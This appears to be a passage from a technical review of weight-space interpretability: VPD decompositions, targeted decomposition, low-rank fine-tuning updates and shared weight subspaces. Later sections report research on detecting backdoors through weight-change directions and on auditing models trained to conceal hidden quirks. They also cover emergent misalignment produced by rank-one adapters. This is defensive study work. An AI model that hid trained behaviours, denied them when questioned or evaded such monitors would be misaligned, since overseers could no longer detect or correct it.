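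A second test compared the directions that components write. In a 4,000-feature transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match (a cosine above 0.5) in the larger version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the components in the half-size run had more than one match in the largest run. This is weaker evidence than the flat count, because VPD components from different runs often have no match at all. Across runs of the same decomposition with different random seeds, the average cosine was only 0.48 for the closest writing directions, 0.52 for the closest reading directions, and 0.28 for whole rank-one components.

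These values are well above those for untrained components (about 0.13 for single vectors and 0.01 for rank-one matrices), so the runs partly agree. But transcoders trained the usual way agree better, with averages of 0.61 and 0.81 for the two kinds. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a stable number of components would not show that any individual component is a unique part of the network.

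### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the important VPD components. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, however they counted them. In a test where a language model had to spot which of several passages did not activate a given part, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

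The comparison of losses favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD no longer had a general advantage. Some transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had been trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Swapping the conditions raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5, whereas VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP layer does. VPD is less able to do this because it keeps the original nonlinear functions and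 changes only the strengths of the components.

### Attention computed by several heads together

Most of the decompositions of attention described so far treat each head separately. VPD decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for their keys. A query component therefore reads one direction v and writes a vector u with six blocks of 128 numbers, one for each head. If key component d reads v′ and writes u′, the attention score in one head is

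Σ (v·r)(v′·s)(uᵀR_τu′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of query and key components, u and u′ are restricted to that head's block, and R_τ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

In the model's second layer, one pair of components accounts for much of the attention to the previous token. The auxiliary network marks the query component, number 316, as important on 96.7% of tokens and the key component, number 329, on 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed component 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query component had no visible effect on average attention.

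A rotary head can favour the previous token by giving every token nearly the same query and key, because the score then depends only on distance. Component 316 probably helps several heads do this. It also interacts with a component of the key matrix that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, and this interaction directs attention to the boundaries between phrases. Different heads attend to these boundaries at different distances.

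Query component 308 is more selective and responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key component for "it" and another for "there", mostly in one head and more weakly in a second. It also responds to "is" in "he is", but its causal importance there is usually zero because no matching key component is active, so the product is small.

Decomposing each head separately can hide a component that two heads share. Suppose heads A and B both have a rule that reads a direction p from the query token. This is B's only rule, but A has a second, equally strong rule that reads a direction q. The cosine between p and q is 0.1, as is the cosine between the key directions of A's two rules. B's query-side singular vector is then p itself, but neither of A's has a cosine above 0.74 with p, as in the earlier example of mixed features. Someone who compared the two SVDs could conclude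 that the heads read different things.

But VPD's penalties favour shared components. If six heads read the same direction, a single component that serves all six counts once, while six separate components count six times. Most query and key components had some weight in every head, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as only weak evidence of a shared computation. The ablation of component 316 is better evidence that the heads read a common direction, but whether they share one mechanism or have six similar ones depends partly on how one counts mechanisms.

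The heads seem to share less in what they copy than in where they attend. The subspaces that their output–value matrices read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Similarly, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small mostly needs one direction to find the previous token but apparently needs many to pass on what it copies.

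### Small circuits that reproduce the answer

The model continues "The princess lost" with "her" with a probability of 0.586. To trace how it does this, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that still produced "her". Without random or adversarial masks, six components were enough, and their roles form a plausible account. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With all other components removed, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

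When an adversary chose which of the other components to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 components, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six components are enough to favour "her" but do not suppress the pathways that lead to other words. They expect the same problem in any circuit search that uses masks without an adversary, as a large part of the literature does. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, did not adversarially test the learned masks they used to select singular directions.

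The figure of 150 may be too high, because the adversary worked on a single prompt and could exploit the kind of accidental interference that Bushnaq and colleagues try to exclude elsewhere by sharing masks across a batch. Another of their examples, which does not depend on an adversary, shows that the simplified circuit can be misleading about which parts the full model needs. The full model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 as the continuation of "< u , v". Removing the second layer's attention outputs at that position lowers the probability to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the circuit for this prompt, with everything outside the circuit switched off, leaves the probability near 1.

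Even the larger circuits leave a lot unexplained, since they record how strongly one component influences another on a particular prompt but can't be used to calculate the model's output. Rank-one components are also only a proxy for simple mechanisms, because a mechanism can span several matrices and components can interact inside the MLP's nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping components into larger units, but they rarely needed it to interpret the components and did not tune it carefully.

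### Editing one component by hand

If a component does one job, changing the direction it writes should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a component in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

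The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples changed nearby text less than the hand edit, but changed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both. The hand edit needed no such examples, though the decomposition that made it possible took 400,000 training steps. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons, so the experiment shows that such an edit is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

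### Decomposing a model on a few sentences

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have decomposed only the parts of models needed for particular inputs. Christensen and Smith first applied the stochastic method to a toy transformer with two attention heads, trained on an induction task, and recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six matrices needed one component each. The second head's value matrix needed 11, presumably because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. A circuit found by repeatedly truncating SVDs needed more components than this one to match the model's output.

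The decomposed toy model gave nearly the same answers as the original, but its first head's attention pattern differed noticeably (KL divergence of 0.385), so matching the output did not preserve every intermediate step.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model needed 96 components. Some of those in the first MLP layer were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Removing an athlete's corresponding directions from the original model made it much less likely to predict that athlete's sport, with little effect on other examples. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods".

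Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, object that so few inputs leave the components largely undetermined. The two sentences contain fewer than 20 tokens, so the inputs to any matrix span fewer than 20 of the stream's 768 dimensions. A component's reading direction could change in all the remaining dimensions without changing what the model computes on either sentence. As with low-rank networks fitted to recorded brain activity, a perfect fit to the sentences does not make it possible to predict the components' effects on other text.

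### Targeted decomposition

To avoid this, Vigouroux and Sharkey train on two streams of text, the target inputs and ordinary text. On the target inputs, an adversary can weaken the remainder Δ, so the components must perform the computation without relying on it. On ordinary text, Δ is always fully on and can perform the rest of the computation. The penalty on importance applies to both streams, which discourages components from being active on ordinary text unless they are also necessary there.

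They compared the two approaches on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". When they decomposed the model on these two prompts alone, removing any of the components seriously disrupted its predictions on ordinary text. Their targeted version found 248 components, some active on only one of the prompts. Removing those erased one completion and left predictions on other text virtually unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

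In a more demanding test, the researchers swapped the writing directions within two pairs of components, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer, and rescaled them to match. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. Most other predictions barely changed. The training procedure does not reward components for working after such a swap, and the researchers report that they tried only these two pairs. This is the best evidence so far that the reading and writing directions of individual components match separate steps in a model's computation, at least for short memorised sequences.

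The targeted method also gives more consistent results. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model twice on the same two prompts, and the components from the two runs agreed strongly, especially in their input directions. When they decomposed the model on both prompts together, 69 of the 77 components closely matched components found from one prompt or the other. The consistency may just be because a narrower task has fewer equally good solutions.

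They also targeted a much broader behaviour, writing CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, they obtained 1,638 components, with about 90 needed per token on average. A model made only of these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but failed on other programming languages and on English, where the divergence was at least 2. Many of the components are also active on other text, so removing all of them would damage more than CSS. By selecting components that were rarely active elsewhere, they found some whose removal affected only CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

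These results come from a small group of researchers who build on each other's work. Sharkey helped develop nearly all the methods described here, and Christensen and Smith thank him, Bushnaq and Braun for frequent discussions. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that their largest model is tiny by current standards and that editing general knowledge will be harder than editing a two-letter completion.

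Another difficulty affects every method that defines importance by ablation. Suppose a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the same answer alone, as GPT-2 small seems to have when other heads take over from its name movers. A decomposition can mark one as important and the other as unneeded, because the answer stays the same whatever happens to the second. In targeted decomposition, the second mechanism could then end up in Δ, even though the original model uses both.

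## Low-rank weight changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with a trained matrix W₀ and ends with W₀ + ΔW. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract W₀ and study ΔW alone. This may be easier than decomposing W₀, because ΔW contains only what the extra training changed.

The rank of ΔW is a poor indicator of the rank of the fine-tuned matrix, W₀ + ΔW. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of full rank and ΔW has rank one, the sum still has rank at least 4,095. ΔW can also have full rank when the model has learned nothing new, as when every weight shrinks by 1% and ΔW = −0.01W₀.

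### Adapters with a fixed rank

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W₀ and trains a small "adapter" that is added to it. If W₀ is m × n, the adapter is

ΔW = BA

where B is m × r, A is r × n and r is usually far smaller than m or n. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, describe the standard set-up. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model is unchanged at first, and a constant α/r scales the product. Full fine-tuning trains mn numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains mr + rn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 256.

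The maximum rank of a LoRA adapter is a design choice, as it is for an attention head, so finding eight non-zero singular values only confirms that r was set to 8. LoRA often matches full fine-tuning on tasks such as text classification, which shows that a low-rank change is enough for those tasks, but unrestricted training may still produce a change of higher rank.

### Intruder dimensions

To find out whether the two methods change a model in the same way, Shuttleworth and colleagues computed the SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compared each of the tuned matrix's top ten singular vectors with all the original ones, and called it an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every one of them was below a chosen threshold. A vector can be nearly orthogonal to each original singular vector even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions,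 a vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 ≈ 0.016 with each.

LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256 when Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on code or mathematics. In the mathematics model, they disappeared at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same contrast in RoBERTa, a smaller model they trained on six classification tasks.

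The limit on rank probably explains part of this. Suppose the squared entries of ΔW add up to 1. If eight directions share that total equally, each has a singular value of 0.35, but if 4,096 directions share it, each has only 0.016. The singular values of a concentrated change are therefore more likely to exceed those already in W₀, which would place its directions among the strongest. The scaling constant α also affects the number of intruder dimensions. With α fixed at 8, even adapters of very high rank had them, while setting α to 2r gave fewer. Both settings reached the same accuracy on the target task.

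Intruder dimensions also affect how much the model forgets. Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix and measured performance on the fine-tuning task and on other material. In a Llama 2 model tuned on mathematics, cutting these directions to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by only 0.1%. Weakening original singular directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

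That comparison is not quite fair, because weakening an intruder dimension moves the matrix back towards W₀, while weakening an original direction moves it further away. A stricter test would weaken some other part of ΔW by the same amount. Still, the small loss of accuracy shows that good performance on the fine-tuning task did not require the most prominent new directions at full strength.

After training on one task, models fine-tuned with LoRA generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, although high learning rates could reverse this. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones, and each task added its own intruder dimensions.

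### The rank of reinforcement-learning updates

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, usually trains all the weights, so any low rank in ΔW would not come from an adapter. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The changes were sparse but not low-rank. In the four models where they report it, the average rank of the updates was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. A sparse matrix can have full rank, as the identity matrix does with only one non-zero entry in each row.

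*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the updates in nearly the opposite way, as "low-rank yet effective". It keeps only a rank-one part of the update, tests the resulting models on six benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA, and attributes the gains to a small set of subspaces. It also finds low-rank structure after DPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update to a DPO-trained model had a rank of 99.8% of the maximum.

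A weight update can be both full rank and approximately low-rank, because rank is the number of nonzero singular values, however small they are. An update with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.01 has full rank, but keeping only the first direction might preserve most of its effect.

Rounding could produce such a tail of small singular values. The models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps about two to three significant digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A change of less than half that gap disappears when the weight is saved, and a larger one is rounded to a whole number of gaps. Because the gap depends on the size of each weight, a small rank-one change could end up as a sparse matrix of nearly full rank.

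Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run. This supports their view that the other weights play little part in training, but it does not rule out rounding as the reason they stayed the same, since freezing a weight whose changes are too small to store makes no difference.

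### Watching activations along ΔW

If fine-tuning adds a behaviour, the strongest singular directions of ΔW may reveal when the model uses it. This would help with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. A researcher who doesn't know the trigger can't collect examples of it, so methods that learn from activations have little relevant data.

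Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, propose a monitor that needs only the two sets of weights and ordinary text:

1. Compute ΔW for the attention-output matrix and the MLP output matrix in every layer, and take the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each. These are directions in the residual stream.
2. As the model processes ordinary conversations, record the highest and lowest cosine between a token's activation and each direction.
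3. Flag any new text with a cosine outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

They tested the monitor on models whose backdoors make them comply with harmful requests, and on models trained to "unlearn" a topic. The table's detection rate is the share of triggered prompts, or of questions about the unlearned topic, that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's reply. False alarms are ordinary conversations that it flagged.

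| Model | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous knowledge (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |
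| Unlearned harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor detection rates as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the model at 66.7%. They attribute its lower rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the method may miss later uses of a trigger that has already appeared in the traffic, because the recorded range then includes it.

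If n texts arrive in random order, the latest one has at most a 2/n chance of being a new maximum or minimum along a given direction. The false-alarm rate across t directions is therefore at most 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual text may be a new extreme along many directions at once.

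The most useful direction may not be the strongest. In one model with a backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Subtracting the base model's weights also matters, because when Zhong and Raghunathan used singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight change, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

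They also tried to interpret directions without looking for a known behaviour. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had a language model label each direction from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it. For Qwen, 26 labels mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The label counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but not the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

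Other labels are harder to interpret. About half of the labels for OLMo and Llama, and two-thirds of those for Qwen, contained the word "multilingual". This may reflect which texts produce extreme activations more than it reflects fine-tuning. OLMo's training data are public, and political content made up 2–4% of the samples Zhong and Raghunathan checked, but none of the model's labels mentioned it. They suggest that training on data about a topic may not be enough to change the model's behaviour.

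### Keeping only the strongest direction

In a 2026 audit, researchers replaced every weight change ΔW with its strongest singular direction, hoping to remove one learned behaviour and keep another. They used AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA-tuned models. Each model has one of 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to certain users, and was further trained not to admit to it.

The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions, asking it to disclose any unusual behavior. GPT-5 then read the replies and made ten guesses at the model's quirk, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned their quirk from synthetic documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. The lower range was close to the results of other methods.

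The adapters' singular values suggest one explanation. In the document-trained adapter that the researchers examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first singular direction held at least half of the sum of squared singular values. Adapters trained on conversations were less concentrated. Perhaps the first direction of a document-trained adapter carries the quirk and the weaker ones carry the concealment, so truncation removes only the concealment. If the quirk and the concealment had similar strengths, the SVD could mix them, as it mixes two attention rules of equal strength, and truncation would not separate them.

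But the two groups differed before any concealment training, when models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations only 10.5%. Documents can state that the model has a certain habit, which example conversations only display. Even a truncation that perfectly undid the concealment would therefore do worse on the conversation-trained models when success is measured by confessions. The gap in success rates is consistent with a difference in geometry but doesn't establish one.

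The paper describes the separation of quirk and concealment as unverified. One could test it by keeping only the second direction, or by shrinking the whole adapter to the same total size. If the model confessed just as often with the shrunken adapter, the benefit would come from weakening the fine-tuning rather than from selecting a direction.

AuditBench may also be an easy case, because each model has a single quirk. The researchers tried the same method on an adapter that had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The adapter's matrices had much higher stable ranks. With one direction per matrix, the ten guesses included none of the biases. With two or three directions, they included three biases. GPT-5 suggested a reward model as a possible cause only when the method used three directions per matrix.

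### Rank-one adapters that change general conduct

A rank-one adapter can change a model's behavior outside the subject it was trained on. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, and found that a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce the effect.

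A rank-one adapter responds to only one direction in its input and adds a multiple of one direction to the layer's output, so it cannot store separate rules for lying, giving dangerous advice and praising violence. Later layers must produce all of these behaviours from that one added direction, so the model presumably already had the mechanisms for them before fine-tuning.

In a companion study, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group trained nine rank-one adapters in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction also suppressed misbehaviour in models trained on different data and with higher-rank adapters, which is good evidence that the models share part of the mechanism behind it.

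The shared direction did not explain everything the adapters had learned. Six of the nine contributed to misalignment in general, but two specialised in the subject of the training data. The shared direction also came from activations, not from an SVD of ΔW, so the result does not show that an adapter's writing direction would identify the behaviour. The experimenters had again fixed each adapter's rank in advance, so their results show how small a change is sufficient, not how many directions full fine-tuning would use.

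### Do many models share a subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture tend to converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their data or initialisation. If so, one could store a model as a few coefficients and train a new one by adjusting only those coefficients.

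The calculation is a form of principal component analysis. For each layer, it stacks the matching matrices from all the models, treating every column (or every row) as a data point. It then subtracts the average data point, takes an SVD and keeps the strongest directions. The test is to project a model's weights onto these directions and measure how well the model still works.

Most of the large collections consist of models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, W₀. The calculation subtracts one average column, which removes only a small part of W₀ and leaves the rest in every model's matrix. Suppose the squared entries of W₀ after this subtraction add up to 100, and those of each ΔW add up to 1. Even if the ΔWs have nothing in common, about 99% of the total would come from W₀, so the shared directions would mostly be those of W₀.

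The unrelated subspaces that Kaushik and colleagues use as a reference in their main figure are therefore the wrong baseline. To test whether fine-tuning converges, one could subtract W₀ from each model's weights, analyse the resulting ΔWs, and repeat the analysis after applying a different random rotation to each ΔW. The rotations would preserve the singular values of each ΔW but destroy any agreement between models in their directions. The 177 GPT-2 models may also be less varied than one would expect from so many, because many of them come from a single Hugging Face account and have names that refer to software projects.

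A second baseline is to truncate each model's weight matrices using their own SVDs. Kaushik and colleagues used 16 shared directions to rebuild five vision transformers that they had left out when calculating those directions. They report an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the original models. By their formula, each rebuilt matrix has a rank of at most 17 (16 directions plus the average), while a typical matrix in these models has at least 768 rows. If the models really work at such a low rank, truncating each one separately should work at least roughly as well, and the result would mainly be about individual models. A comparison with that truncation is needed to show what the sharing adds.

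The 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral 7B avoid the first problem, because an adapter does not include W₀. Kaushik and colleagues stacked the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and found that 16 or fewer directions held most of the information. But each adapter has rank 16, so if the training runs all began with the same random A, and A changed only a little, the stacked A matrices would have about 16 dominant directions for that reason alone. A shared starting point would not explain a shared subspace for B, which starts at zero.

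Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that different pairs of A and B can give the same product ΔW, and note that one could analyse ΔW instead.

The shared directions carry over to new tasks. On nine tasks left out of the calculation, the original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Adapters rebuilt from the shared directions scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other adapters, and 72.3 when they came from 450. The improvement suggests that the additional adapters supplied something useful, but it is harder to judge how much without the score of Mistral with no adapter. Kaushik and colleagues also tried the leftover directions, which did far worse, but those account for less of the weights by construction.

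Networks trained from scratch provide the cleanest test of the role of shared initialisation. Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers had separate random starts and mostly unrelated datasets. Rebuilding each one from directions found in the other models lowered mean accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9%. However, the shared directions describe only the small spatial filters, most of which are 1 × 1 or 3 × 3. The space for a 3 × 3 filter has just nine dimensions, and training on natural images tends to produce smooth filters and edge detectors. The calculation doesn't cover how each network combines its channels, where most of the differences between networks could lie.

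There is less reason to expect whole weight matrices to agree across networks. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and Schiffman's separately trained transformers carried the same information in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Kaushik and colleagues tested 20 networks, each trained from scratch to generate one 3D shape. Rebuilding the networks from directions that kept 95% of the variance raised their average distance from the true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, even though the directions had been calculated using those same networks. A stronger test would leave each network out of that calculation in turn, count the directions needed to keep 95% of the variance, and compare that count with the count for matrices that have the same spectra but random orientations.
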